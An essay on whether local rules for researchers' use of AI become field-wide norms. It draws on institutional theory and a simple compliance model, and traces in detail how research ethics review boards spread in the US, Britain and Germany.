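# Whether local rules on AI use in research become field-wide norms

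## What it takes for a local rule to become a field's norm

Universities, research groups, journals, conferences, funders and AI companies have each written rules on how researchers may use artificial intelligence, most of them since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The rules differ on points as basic as whether researchers may draft text with a chatbot and whether they have to tell anyone. According to *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a report on an editors' panel at that year's Joint Statistical Meetings, AI tools became an ordinary part of scholarly work before journals, universities and professional societies had reached stable norms for them. Whether any of these rules will become a norm for a whole field is an open question.

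Older research rules also started locally, including committee review of experiments on human subjects and of work with recombinant DNA, and journals' requirements that authors share data or register clinical trials. Some spread much further than others, which makes them useful for judging the AI rules.

### One researcher under four rules

The *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026) makes non-use the default at the AI Accountability Lab, a group at Trinity College Dublin that mostly evaluates AI systems and their consequences. Members who want to use generative AI have to justify it. The lab accepts some code generation where the researcher has set the design. It strongly questions using AI to generate hypotheses or synthesise findings, and it calls heavy use wholly unacceptable for any of its work.

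The postdoc sends a paper to *Science*. That journal permitted AI use with disclosure as of early 2026, according to the comparison of journal policies in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists. Suppose also that the postdoc's university forbids staff to paste unpublished data into commercial chatbots, and that the funder wants a declaration of AI use in every grant proposal. (These two rules are made up for the example.)

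If a chatbot largely wrote a literature summary and the author disclosed this, the summary could now satisfy the journal but break the group's rule. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) give researchers in this position a common reference, but they are non-binding, and specific legal or policy requirements take precedence over them. Nobody has authority over all four bodies to settle the conflict. Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* describes AI governance in general this way, using the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's term "polycentric" for a system with many centres of decision, overlapping responsibilities and no final authority.

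### Rules, norms and three measurements

A *local rule* is a rule that one body sets for those under its authority. A *field-wide norm* is a rule that most researchers in a field expect one another to follow, whichever body they belong to. A rule is *binding* when breaking it has a consequence, such as lost funding, a rejected paper or a legal penalty. A rule can be binding without being a norm, as when one journal rejects papers for something that all other journals allow. Thanking colleagues who commented on a draft is a norm that isn't binding, because nobody punishes researchers who forget.

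Whether a rule "worked" can mean at least three things, and *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) has an example of each. *Adoption* is the share of bodies that have the rule. Of the 5,114 journals examined, 70% had an AI policy. *Compliance* is the share of researchers covered by the rule who follow it. Among 75,000 papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed AI use. *Effect* is whether the rule achieves its purpose. AI-assisted writing rose steeply, with no significant difference between journals with and without a policy.

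The figure of 76 in 75,000 understates compliance, because authors who didn't use AI had nothing to disclose. But even if only one author in ten had used AI, the compliance rate would be about 1%. The growth of AI writing would be a fair test of a rule meant to restrain it, but most of these policies mainly asked for disclosure. A disclosure rule could in principle succeed even if AI use rose sharply, as long as readers knew about that use.

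### How a rule travels

A local rule can spread to the rest of a field by five main routes. Other bodies copy it. Researchers pick up the practice in their training and carry it to their next job. Funders make the rule a condition of funding, as the US Public Health Service did in 1966 with ethical review of research on human subjects. Journals make it a condition of publication, as many did with the deposit of gene sequences in public databases. Legislatures write it into law.

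In *The iron cage revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983, reprinted 2000) explained why such pressures make organisations alike. They argued that the main force behind bureaucracy had shifted from market competition to the state and the professions, and that once organisations form a recognisable field, people who try to change their own organisations make them increasingly similar. They named three processes. Coercive pressure comes from bodies an organisation depends on, and it covers the routes through funding, publication and law. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when they are uncertain. Normative pressure works through the professions, whose members share a training and move between employers.

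All of them acted on WNET, New York's public television station. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells how the station, which depended partly on government money, had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington when the Reagan administration cut the budget. Its competitors' example and the growing professionalization of the industry's staff also influenced it. Consultants, who were spreading a handful of models around the country, advised it to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a top-down structure. Under these pressures, WNET came to look like any other broadcaster.

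In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture forty years on, Powell (2023) sets out the theory's conditions. Where competition is fierce and weeds out poor performers, competition alone makes organisations similar. Elsewhere, organisations may still converge if they belong to a well-structured field and meet at least one of three conditions: they answer to common regulation, success is ambiguous, or professional projects and certification are active among them. Research meets these conditions rather well. In particular, no university can easily tell which AI policy leads to better science, and that ambiguity makes copying attractive.

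Convergence is far from certain. Beckert (2010) argued that the mechanisms DiMaggio and Powell identified can also push organisations apart. Powell's own list of criticisms includes cases where professional groups clash and where a practice established in a department blocks another practice higher up. A lab with a strong default of not using AI might similarly obstruct a university that wants everyone to use AI and disclose it.

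The routes also differ in whom they reach and when. A funding condition can stop work before it starts, but it reaches only people who want that funder's money. A publication condition reaches anyone who wants to publish, in any country, though usually after the work is over. A law covers everybody, but only in one jurisdiction. Imitation takes the least effort, but it mostly changes written rules rather than practice.

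### Rules that stay on paper

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why an organisation might adopt a rule without changing its practice, and the explanation does not depend on bad faith. Outsiders such as courts, funders and the public come to see certain policies and departments as the mark of a properly run organisation. An organisation without them looks negligent, so it adopts them and gains legitimacy, whether or not they help the work. An everyday example is the No Smoking sign, which a building needs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces it.

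A general rule fits some particular work badly and conflicts with other rules that the organisation has adopted for the same sort of reason. Strict enforcement would put these failures on record, so the organisation "decouples" its formal rules from its daily activity. It leaves the details to professionals, trusts their good faith, keeps its goals vague and inspects as little as it can. Meyer and Rowan remarked that hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and tend to ignore information on cure rates. Outside bodies go along with this because accepting a credential at face value is easier than checking it.

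For research rules this predicts *paper compliance*, in which people meet the formal requirement without changing their practice. It also predicts a shortage of evidence, since the bodies best placed to measure compliance have reasons not to measure it. He and Bu's figures, which show wide adoption and almost no disclosure, fit these predictions. They do not prove decoupling, because authors who misunderstood the rule would produce the same pattern, and misunderstanding is common. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports that 74% of researchers in an Oxford University Press survey were unclear about when to disclose AI use.

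Meyer and Rowan offered a theory with illustrations but no measurements, and *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review, notes that research on decoupling remained thin for decades. They also did not condemn decoupling. When rules fit poorly, trusting professionals may be the most reasonable way to get good work from them.

### Imposed, promoted and spontaneous norms

Baronchelli (2024), in *Shaping new norms for AI*, distinguished norms that a formal authority such as a government imposes by regulation, norms that an informal authority promotes, and norms that arise spontaneously as individuals coordinate with their neighbours. He used "norm" loosely, for both regulations and conventions. Journals and universities count as informal authorities in his scheme because they can enforce a rule only within their own remit. The rule may still be binding there, since a journal can reject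 a paper even though it cannot stop the author from using AI.

Baronchelli saw several weaknesses in norms that informal authorities promote. These bodies have to act at once when a new tool appears, so they write rules for the technology of the moment. They also watch one another, as when Springer, *Science* and *JAMA* all decided early that ChatGPT could not be an author. Where such copying is strong, a field's standard may come from whoever moved first or has the most prestige, with no trial of the alternatives. Universities could have served as a natural experiment by each trying a different approach to AI, but Baronchelli expected most of them to copy.

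Models and experiments suggest that with spontaneous norms, by contrast, several conventions compete for a long time with no clear leader, and then one rapidly takes over. That convention need not be the best, and a committed minority can later overturn it. One set of laboratory experiments put the necessary minority at about 25% of the population, though modelling has suggested less. By this account, a norm on AI use might arrive suddenly and with little warning.

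This applies less directly to research rules, because the conventions in those experiments were names for things, and everyone gains by using the same names. A researcher who hides AI use may do better than colleagues who admit to it, especially when everyone else is honest. Baronchelli observed that once a norm is in place, it is in everyone's interest to comply. That is true of shaking hands, but it is true of disclosure only if something leaves a researcher worse off for hiding AI use.

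### The arithmetic of compliance

The individual's choice can be put as an inequality. A researcher complies when

cost of complying < personal conviction + (chance of detection × penalty)

Personal conviction is how much an author minds breaking the rule even if nobody finds out. Suppose a journal requires authors to log and disclose their AI use. All the numbers that follow are invented. The work of logging and the risk that reviewers will think less of the paper together count as 10 points against following the rule. Her conviction counts as 4 points, and the penalty, a retracted paper, counts as 100.

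If the journal catches 1% of violations, the right-hand side is 4 + 0.01 × 100 = 5, which is less than 10, so she does not disclose. If the journal catches 10%, the right-hand side is 4 + 0.10 × 100 = 14, so she does. Only the detection rate differs between the two cases, and her choice changes at 6%, where the two sides are equal.

Changing any of the other terms could also change her mind. With detection stuck at 1%, the penalty would have to exceed 600 points, which is more than most journals could impose. Training that raised her conviction above 9 would be enough, and so would anything that reduced the burden of complying below 5. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) takes this last approach, proposing written guidance for hiring, tenure and promotion committees on how to read a statement of AI use without penalising researchers for being candid.

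Violations of AI rules are hard to detect. Baronchelli named the difficulty of verifying compliance as the main limitation of journals' policies on AI text. Software for detecting such text is often inaccurate and may disadvantage people who write in a second language, according to a 2025 review of editorial policies cited in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*. False alarms are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence. Suppose the journal catches 10% of violators but also wrongly punishes 5% of the authors who obeyed. The same author now loses 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 15 points by obeying and 14 by violating, so she goes back to hiding her AI use.

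The inequality's weakest point is that it treats conviction as fixed. People mind breaking a rule more when everyone around them follows it, and colleagues who share an expectation notice violations that an editor would miss. A field-wide norm therefore raises both conviction and the chance of detection, which may explain why an established norm can survive with little formal policing.

### Why one strict journal may lose its authors

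Now suppose the author can choose between two equally prestigious journals, and only Journal A enforces the rule, with the 10% detection rate. If she submits to A, she loses 10 points if she complies and 14 if she does not. Journal B has no rule, so she loses nothing by submitting there. She will choose B unless she cares about disclosure for its own sake.

On the editors' side, again with invented numbers, each journal values having honest disclosures at 5 points, and a journal that is strict alone loses submissions worth 20 points to its rival.

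| | Journal A | Journal B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is strict | 0 | 0 |
| Only A is strict | −15 | +20 |
| Both are strict | +5 | +5 |

Both editors would prefer the bottom row to the top one, but neither can reach it alone. If they adopt the rule on the same day, authors have no laxer journal to submit to and the loss of 20 disappears. Universities face a similar problem. Baronchelli pointed out that a university with a strict code cannot keep students from enrolling at one with different rules.

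Journals that agree to adopt a rule together may still have a reason to break the agreement. In the table, B would gain 20 points by quietly dropping the rule and only 5 by keeping it, so it would need outside pressure to comply, such as from a publishers' association that can expel members. B would have less to gain from dropping the rule if it already rejected most submissions. Extra submissions might then be worth only 2 points, and B would keep the rule without outside pressure. A journal so prestigious that authors will accept the extra burden can also go first at little risk, and others may then copy it. Funders avoid much of this problem because a grant condition applies whichever journal the researcher picks.

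All of this assumes that somebody enforces the rule. At 1% detection, an author with no conviction about the rule loses only one point by ignoring it and has little reason to submit elsewhere. A journal can therefore adopt an AI policy without checking compliance and keep nearly all its submissions, which is one reason high adoption is weak evidence of a norm.

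## Review boards for research on human subjects

In 1953 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the research arm of the US Public Health Service, opened the Clinical Center, a hospital where doctors studied patients and healthy volunteers and tried procedures that ordinary hospitals did not offer. On 17 November that year, NIH adopted a rule for the hospital, called "group consideration", that required a committee of colleagues to examine certain experiments before they began. Today's institutional review boards (IRBs), the US committees that must approve research on human subjects in advance, descend from this one hospital's rule.

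Frankel (1972), in *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects*, reconstructed the procedure from NIH papers and interviews with the officials involved. The investigator kept primary responsibility for the study. Each institute within NIH had a committee for hazardous projects, and a Clinical Research Committee reported through the hospital's Medical Board to the NIH director, who made the final decision. Investigators had to explain the study in terms the subject could follow, and they needed written consent if the study was unusually hazardous.

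The Clinical Research Committee reviewed every project with healthy volunteers, most of whom were members of religious groups serving out of duty to their faith. It reviewed a project with patients only if an institute or a director referred it as unusually hazardous or as a departure from accepted practice. James Shannon, who directed NIH from 1955 to 1968, recalled that officials had thought it intrusive for an administrative body to come between doctor and patient. When he read the institutes' protocols some years later, he found investigators calling a procedure safe because somebody had already used it on patients with a particular disease. Sick people were undergoing nonstandard procedures with less review than healthy volunteers would have had.

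In *A form of Practical Machinery*, a history of the British committees, Hedgecoe draws on the sociologist Laura Stark's archival work to argue that the Clinical Center's doctors wanted the group consideration procedure partly to keep NIH's own lawyers and policymakers out of their research.

### Nine years with few imitators

Other hospitals had some reason to copy the procedure. American courts judged doctors largely by accepted professional practice and had tended to treat experiments as malpractice, so a recognised form of review might have protected investigators in court. In 1960 NIH paid the Law-Medicine Research Institute at Boston University to find out what researchers were actually doing. In 1962 the institute wrote to 86 departments of medicine, and 52 replied.

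Nine of the departments that answered had a procedural document for clinical research, and another five were drafting one or said they favoured having one. But the Boston researchers read the nine documents and found that only two applied to all clinical research. So about 4% of the departments that answered had a general rule, and the share may have been lower among those that did not answer. Sixteen departments used special consent forms.

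NIH had not pressed them. It spent far more on grants to outside institutions than it had before the war, but its grant reviewers judged scientific merit and had no set of ethical principles to apply. In the late 1950s officials considered adopting the Nuremberg Code, the principles the judges set out at the trial of Nazi doctors. They dropped the idea because they could not devise one code that would fit the whole range of biomedical experiments. They also believed that grants should come without conditions, and that controlling how scientists spent them would violate scientific freedom.

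### How NIH came to require review

Shannon's view began to change after a surgeon at a university hospital transplanted an animal's kidney into a patient. The transplant failed. Shannon was distressed that the surgeon had consulted nobody at the medical school or the university, and that the operation, on the evidence of the time, was unlikely to help the patient or yield new knowledge. In early 1964 he had Robert Livingston, an NIH official, study how institutions controlled such research and what NIH should do about it.

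Newspapers were by then reporting on the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn. In 1963 Chester Southam, a cancer researcher at the Sloan-Kettering Institute, had injected live cancer cells into 22 of its patients with the agreement of Emanuel Mandel, the hospital's director of medicine. The doctors did not mention cancer to the patients, because Southam was sure the injections were safe and thought the word would upset people needlessly. New York's regulators found both men guilty of unprofessional conduct and put them on probation. The Public Health Service had helped to pay for the study, and when a lawsuit followed, the hospital demanded that the Service take over its defence. The Service refused and the parties settled, but officials had seen that they were legally vulnerable. At a meeting in September 1965 one participant said that the Service would "look pretty bad" in court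 without any procedure for learning of such problems.

Livingston's group reported in November 1964. It argued that NIH was in no position to shape medical ethics, that a code or set of standards from NIH would probably hinder research, and that a body outside the government should write any guidelines. Shannon found this "wholly unsatisfactory". He took the report to mean that what scientists did inside their own institutions was not the concern of the agency that funded them.

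Shannon did accept one of Livingston's premises, that a federal code would not work. His plan left the standards to the institutions and required only that each have a mechanism for review. He took it to the National Advisory Health Council, an outside body. Dael Wolfle, a council member, later explained the plan's appeal by saying that national rules would have to be either so vague that everyone interpreted them differently or so specific that they tried to cover every kind of study. Shannon also wanted the restriction to come from the council because its members worked in research institutions, and he thought scientists would take it better from them than from federal bureaucrats.

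The council passed its resolution on 3 December 1965, and on 8 February 1966 the Surgeon General, William Stewart, turned it into an order. The Public Health Service would award no new, renewed or continued grant for clinical research on human beings unless a committee of the investigator's colleagues had first reviewed the plan. The committee had to assess the rights and welfare of the subjects, the methods of obtaining informed consent, and the risks and potential medical benefits.

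The officials in Frankel's account explained the local design by their respect for scientific freedom and the impossibility of supervising thousands of grants from Washington. Stark (2007), in *Victims in Our Own Minds?*, found in the government's files that NIH's lawyers also wanted universities and hospitals to be responsible for mistreated subjects. Stewart's predecessor had insisted that scientists who had passed peer review could be trusted, which the lawyers dismissed, and Stewart agreed to their plan. The two accounts are compatible, and both help explain why the order contained no ethical standard. Stewart told the institutions that their own "wisdom and sound professional judgment" would settle what counted as informed consent or acceptable risk. The government could check whether a committee existed, but it had no standard for judging the committee's decisions.

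Few institutions could afford to refuse the review requirement. In 1970 NIH provided about 53% of all federal support for medical research, and slightly over 30% of its more than 11,000 research grants involved human subjects. Medical schools had no other funder of that size. Frankel reported little opposition, though some researchers complained of red tape and some psychologists pointed out that their experiments depended on deceiving the subjects.

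### From grant condition to federal law

The original order asked for a separate promise of review with every grant application. Many institutions misread it and sent in one promise for the whole institution. By 1 July 1966 NIH had decided to accept this practice. Each institution would file one *assurance*, a written promise to review research according to the funder's policy, and it would cover all later applications. The assurance had to describe the committee's expertise, its method of review, and how the institution would ensure that researchers followed the committee's advice.

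The single assurance saved paperwork, but NIH officials also hoped that an institution which had set up a committee for their grants would use it to review all its research on human subjects. *The Institutional Review Board and Beyond* (Edgar and Rothman, 1995) reported that the vast majority of academic institutions did this, whoever funded the research, so a condition of one agency's grants had become ordinary practice at universities.

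NIH was less successful at finding out whether the committees met. Some institutions objected to certifying that they had reviewed each application, and in March 1967 the Public Health Service dropped the requirement. Until the Service restored it in May 1969, an institution could hold an assurance without confirming that anyone had looked at a particular study.

Congress then became involved because of a scandal. In July 1972 the journalist Jean Heller revealed that the Public Health Service had followed 399 African American men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, for forty years without treating them. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national board, independent of the health department, to regulate all federally funded research on human subjects. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (Schrag 2009) shows from internal memos that the department feared losing control and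 hurried out formal regulations on 30 May 1974. Kennedy's board lacked support in the Senate. Weeks after the regulations, Congress passed the National Research Act, which mostly confirmed what the department had done by requiring institutions with its grants to have review boards.

The Act also set up a temporary commission, which recommended in 1978 that the boards continue, with clearer procedures. In 1991 federal agencies adopted a common version of the regulations, the Common Rule, which seventeen agencies eventually joined. The Food and Drug Administration separately requires board approval for trials of new drugs and devices, including company-funded ones. NIH made a similar arrangement for work with recombinant DNA.

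Review of research on human subjects took 21 years to go from one hospital's procedure to a requirement in federal law. Nearly all of that change came after 1962, once NIH had begun to worry about its own liability.

### What the boards changed

The earliest survey of the boards suggests that many of them did very little. Bernard Barber and colleagues, whose work the National Academies' *Regulatory History* (2003) summarises, asked one person at each of 300 institutions with a biomedical review board about its practice in 1969. At 34% of the institutions, the board had never changed or rejected a project. Lax review probably explains much of this, given what other investigators were publishing at the time. In 1966 the Harvard anaesthetist Henry Beecher had described 22 ethically doubtful experiments, including Southam's, and many came from respected institutions. But some researchers may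 have proposed only sound studies, or cleaned up their plans because they knew a committee would read them.

A few years later, the University of Michigan studied 61 institutions for the commission that Congress had set up and interviewed several thousand board members, researchers and subjects. Boards asked for changes much more often than in Barber's survey, especially to consent procedures. Researchers supported the system overall, though social scientists were less enthusiastic than biomedical researchers. By the late 1970s, then, compliance had improved in the narrow sense that researchers submitted their studies and boards read them.

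The evidence that review left subjects better informed is weaker. The Michigan study came closest to measuring this directly, and it showed no improvement. Nearly all the changes to consent procedures concerned the form rather than the conversation between researcher and subject, and the forms that boards had revised were no more complete or easier to read than the others. Edgar and Rothman observed that boards had no duty to find out whether anyone used the approved wording on the ward, and that their members rarely left the committee room to check.

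Committees also did not always stop bad studies. Researchers at the Willowbrook State School in New York deliberately infected children with hepatitis between 1956 and 1972. An ethics committee had reviewed that study, and one had apparently reviewed the Tuskegee study too. Both continued until press reports caused an outcry.

Edgar and Rothman had no doubt that boards had restrained researchers who would otherwise have weighed the risks less carefully, but their evidence was individual cases rather than measurements. One board required a member to be present whenever a researcher with a casual attitude to consent recruited a subject, and the researcher left within months. At George Washington University, by contrast, researchers studying the cloning of human embryos asked for approval after they had already done the work. The board approved it without knowing this, and made them withdraw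 a summary of their results when it found out.

An institution cannot legally overturn its board's refusal of a study. But it appoints the board's members, and most of them are researchers who will later submit their own studies to the same board. In 1995 the regulations required only one member from outside the institution, and nothing prevented that member from being a trustee's friend.

Federal inspection did little to make up for this. NIH's Office for Protection from Research Risks could check a board's membership list, but it had no money to examine regularly how boards worked. It made only ten site visits in 1994. It generally investigated after a complaint or a news report, as it did at the University of California, Los Angeles, where researchers, with the board's approval, had taken patients with schizophrenia off their medication. Inspectors had almost no chance of discovering a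 weak board, and they would have found it very hard to tell a careful board from one that kept good minutes and approved everything.

According to Edgar and Rothman, local review had rested on the assumptions that research money was plentiful, so delay did little harm; that scientists cared more about the integrity of science than about their institution's income; and that subjects were wary of experiments. By 1995 grants were scarce, universities owned shares in companies whose products their staff tested, and many people with AIDS or cancer were eager to enter trials.

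### One study, many boards

The regulations left terms such as "risk" and "benefit" vague, so each board had to work out what they meant. Stark, who observed boards at American universities, found that they relied on what she calls local precedents. Members treated new studies the way they remembered treating similar ones. This kept each board's decisions consistent over time, but not with the decisions of boards at other universities.

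Variation between local boards does little harm when a study takes place at one site, but when researchers want to run the same study at thirty hospitals, each board may ask for different changes. In a 1994 paper that Hedgecoe cites, Harries and colleagues reported "widely differing responses" when they submitted the protocol of one national survey to local committees in Britain. British researchers had complained of such variation since at least the early 1980s, when the British Medical Association called for a central committee and the Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital doctors, defended local ones.

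Stark did not think inconsistent decisions were necessarily bad. She described a board that stretched the letter of the regulations so that a researcher could recruit the right subjects, because members knew her to be conscientious, which a distant committee could not have known. Edgar and Rothman made a similar point about safety, noting that a nurse who sees a study going wrong can tell somebody in the same building. Stark recommended bringing frustrated researchers onto the boards, handing low-risk studies to small departmental committees, and having investigators attend the meeting at which members discussed their work. Some of the universities she observed did this, and she thought their reviews were the most fruitful. By her own account, though, she had chosen boards she felt comfortable with, and they were among the better ones.

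Governments eventually took the decision away from most of the boards in a multi-site study. Britain set up special committees for such research in 1997. In the United States the debate went on for decades, and Hedgecoe (2016), in *Scandals, Ethics and regulatory change in biomedical research*, identified only one solid step, a new NIH policy in favour of a single board. Since 2020, the revised Common Rule has required a single board for most federally funded studies at several US sites. This spares researchers conflicting demands from different boards, but it does not give the boards a shared standard, because another board might still have decided the same study differently.

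Committee review before a study starts became a norm across medicine, but agreement on what the committees should decide spread much less.

### Interviews and surveys

The 1966 order was about clinical research, and Wolfle later said that the council had certainly not meant it to cover surveys, questionnaires or records. Shannon disagreed because, in his experience, a behavioural scientist who asked an insecure person about sex caused more trouble than a scientist who used a needle. In June 1966 NIH consulted sociologists, psychologists and anthropologists, who warned that committees might lack the competence to judge unfamiliar methods, use reviews to pursue faculty feuds, or approve studies without real scrutiny. The anthropologist Margaret Mead thought the idea absurd because anthropologists worked with informants, not "subjects". In December the Surgeon General nevertheless announced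 that the policy covered the behavioural and social sciences.

According to Schrag, who traced the history through the department's files, officials gave social science only a little thought. The National Research Act referred to "biomedical and behavioral research", while the department's regulations covered any research on human subjects that it funded. Most of the officials who wrote the regulations had medical training, and they were working to a deadline. In 1975 a board at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told a political scientist that he could not interview Boston activists who were breaking the law in their campaign against school busing, because prosecutors might use the interviews against them. His colleague Ithiel de Sola Pool was outraged and led a campaign against the rules.

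The campaign won substantial concessions. New regulations in January 1981 exempted most surveys and interviews and applied only to research that the department funded. The American Sociological Association told its members to "take heart".

The exemptions stayed unchanged in the regulations for ten years, but universities stopped relying on them much sooner. About three months after the regulations appeared, Charles McCarthy, who ran the office that supervised the boards, announced model assurances that encouraged universities to apply the federal standards to all their research. By 1985 E. L. Pattullo, who had chaired Harvard's board, estimated that most universities had signed one. In 1991 the Common Rule narrowed the exemption. Under the 1981 text, a survey on private matters needed review only if its subjects were identifiable, disclosure could harm them, and it dealt with sensitive behaviour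 such as drug use. The new text dropped the last condition and added reputational damage to the list of harms. In 1995 the supervising office advised universities not to let researchers decide for themselves that a study was exempt.

Stark defended the inclusion of social science, arguing that federal protections had never been only about physical harm. Lawyers at NIH wanted to protect people's right to refuse to take part in research, with or without a good reason, even if everyone agreed it was harmless. In the 1960s members of Congress were alarmed by government-funded questionnaires about sex, religion and family life, and critics had noticed that supposedly objective psychological tests favoured people from white middle-class homes. NIH was also funding a good deal of social research. She added that researchers hear mostly horror stories about boards because people don't talk about the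 ones that work smoothly.

She and Schrag agree that officials included social science on purpose, but disagree about whether the officials had good grounds. When the department debated exemptions in 1979, health officials warned that a leaked survey could stigmatise somebody for life, but they gave no example and did not show that boards prevented such leaks. The commission's own survey had covered 2,039 projects, and in only three had a breach of confidentiality harmed or embarrassed a subject. McCarthy took the scarcity of abuses as a sign that the policy worked. Schrag replied that this confused correlation with cause. Abuses would also be rare if interviews were not very dangerous.

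For a study published in the 1970s, the sociologist Laud Humphreys watched men having sex in a public toilet, traced them through their number plates, and interviewed them at home a year later, in disguise and claiming to be conducting a health survey. Many of the men and their families recognised themselves in the published account. But a case like this does not require boards to review all research. Pattullo had proposed exempting research on competent adults unless it involved deceit, intrusion upon the person or the withholding of something the subject needed. Under his proposal, a board would have had to review Humphreys's study but not ordinary interviews. Twelve scholarly and education associations supported the proposal, but the department preferred its own list of exemptions.

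Medical researchers had come to expect one another to go through review, whatever they thought of the paperwork. Many social scientists complied with the binding rule but did not regard it as their own. The difference arose partly because clinical investigators wrote the original procedure and social scientists had little say in it until 1979.

### Britain: a recommendation without a penalty

Hedgecoe writes that research ethics committees, the British equivalent of IRBs, were unknown in Britain in 1966. That may be true only outside the military, because Schmidt's *Creating a ‘Father Confessor’* describes the origins of an independent committee at Porton Down, the country's chemical and biological warfare establishment. In the National Health Service, the number of committees rose from none to 238 in about six years.

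The American order led several leading British teaching hospitals to set up committees in 1966, so that researchers with grants from the US Public Health Service would keep their funding. Sweden's first committee, at the Karolinska Institute, began in the same year for the same reason. In September 1966 Desmond Laurence and two other senior physicians wrote to the president of the Royal College of Physicians, Max Rosenheim. They said that the new committees were unlikely to limit themselves to studies paid for by a foreign country, and that somebody ought to consider the supervision of experiments in general. The College's two-page report, published in July 1967, recommended that every hospital authority make sure that a group of doctors approved all clinical investigations.

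The Ministry of Health liked the committees but did not want hospitals to be responsible for them. If a hospital's managers answered for the ethics of an experiment, the health service might be liable if the experiment went wrong, and laymen would be judging doctors' clinical decisions. The chief medical officer persuaded Rosenheim to agree that the College had intended less than its wording implied. The Ministry's circular of May 1968 recommended the report to hospitals and described the committees as "informal advisory bodies". The Patients Association, a pressure group, complained that the circular was printed on white paper, because hospital administrators knew that they could ignore white circulars and had to act only on pink ones.

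Most hospitals acted on the circular, although none risked losing money or a licence by ignoring it. The government's health department found that at the end of 1971, 238 of the 321 hospitals it asked about had committees, 32 had decided they did not need one, and 51 were still debating. Every teaching hospital was covered by a committee.

Compliance lagged behind. The College had sent its own questionnaire to 345 hospitals, and 58% had answered by spring 1971. Of the responding hospitals that had a committee, only 74% sent all their clinical investigations to it. Many doctors believed that only some research needed ethical supervision and that it was easy to tell which. Two hospitals gave drug trials as an example of studies that needed no approval. Since hospitals that took the matter seriously were presumably more likely to reply, the true rate of referral may have been lower.

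Doctors also dominated the committees, and 187 of the 238 had no other members. When managers at one London hospital asked to approve projects themselves, the department told them that ethical questions were for doctors.

In 1968 NIH refused to pay for a US officer's visit to the National Institute for Medical Research in London unless somebody there reviewed the research. The institute set up a committee only to secure this grant. The committee closed in 1970, partly because it had so little to do.

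In his later paper Hedgecoe calls the American order's effect on Britain a clear example of the coercive pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described. He gives scandal a minor role. The physician Maurice Pappworth published accounts of abusive experiments in 1962 and 1967, both under the title *Human Guinea Pigs*, but the doctors who started the committees were thinking about American grants. Many years later, however, Laurence told Pappworth that the 1962 article had prepared people's minds, including his own, for committees.

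Coercion explains the first few committees better than it does the other two hundred or so. Most British hospitals were not teaching hospitals, and few are likely to have had US grants to protect. They were following their own profession, with some encouragement from the Ministry, which was under pressure from the Patients Association and from questions in Parliament. The government took formal charge of the committees only in 1991. Britain now has more than 80 of them for research in the health service, and they must give an opinion within 60 days, according to *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 2* (2025).

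### Germany: the funder again

Germany had written rules on human experiments long before it had committees to review them. Prussia's education ministry issued an instruction on medical experiments in 1900, and Germany's interior minister issued national guidelines in 1931, after a vaccination trial in Lübeck had killed 77 children. Doctors ignored these rules under the Nazis. No committee checked experiments before they began, so the rules depended on doctors' consciences and the state's will to enforce them.

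In the 1960s, German medical faculties knew about the committees in the United States, Sweden and Britain but hesitated to set up their own. *50 years of the first ethics commission in Germany* (Steger and Kosenko, 2023) suggests that the faculties thought the law and researchers' self-control were sufficient. On 1 December 1971, the German Research Foundation, the country's largest research funder, invited applications for about fifty large research programmes, with a deadline of 1 March 1972. It required an ethics commission's approval for any clinical research on human subjects.

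The University of Ulm, which was five years old and needed the money, had a review commission by the middle of February. Göttingen followed in 1973. The Foundation knew of the American order, but Steger and Kosenko could not show that the Foundation was copying it. They put more weight on two other explanations, the memory of Nazi medical crimes and a fear that younger researchers were becoming less sensitive to those crimes.

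Unlike the Public Health Service in 1966, the Foundation looked closely at the substance of the research. It agreed to fund Ulm's blood research programme in December 1972 but forbade the parts that involved repeated tissue sampling, radioactive isotopes or the removal of patients' bacteria until the researchers had explained them better. It lifted the ban in the autumn of 1973. But Steger and Kosenko found no sign that it ever turned down such a programme on ethical grounds.

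For other research at Ulm, review remained voluntary. Commissions became widespread only after 1979, when the German Medical Association recommended them. Doctors could choose whether to consult one until 1988, when their professional code made it compulsory. A federal law required it for drug trials from 1994.

### Whether funders had to insist

In Britain, Sweden and Germany, the first university or hospital committees appeared because a funder demanded them. The American case is less clear. Seventy per cent of the boards in Barber's survey were older than the 1966 order, which is hard to reconcile with the two general procedures that the Boston researchers found in 1962. Part of the gap comes from whom each team asked. The Boston researchers wrote to departments of medicine, with or without a committee. Barber's team surveyed only institutions that had a board, and relied on one person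 at each for the board's history.

Boards may also have multiplied quickly between 1962 and 1966. Congress made consent a general requirement in trials of experimental drugs in 1962. In March 1965 NIH's heart institute began asking institutions to accept responsibility in writing for hazardous studies, and other NIH institutes soon adopted the principle. Some boards that predate the order may therefore have been a response to earlier pressure from NIH, in which case the order completed a change that NIH had already begun.

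A rule can be widely adopted without a funding condition, at least once a respected professional body has taken it up. Three-quarters of British hospitals had review committees within four years of a recommendation that carried no penalty. It helped that the rule was easy to follow, since the committees were informal, doctors ran them, and nobody checked what they reviewed.

Getting researchers to use a committee was harder. The commission at Ulm received 33 applications in 1987 and 41 in 1988. After consultation became compulsory, it received 17 in the first three months of 1989, a rate of nearly 70 a year. Some of the increase came from drug companies, which now had to submit late-stage trials whether or not anyone at the university took part. The rest suggests that many researchers had known about the commission for years without consulting it. The commission rejected three of the 70 applications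 it received between January 1987 and early October 1988.

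## Biosafety committees

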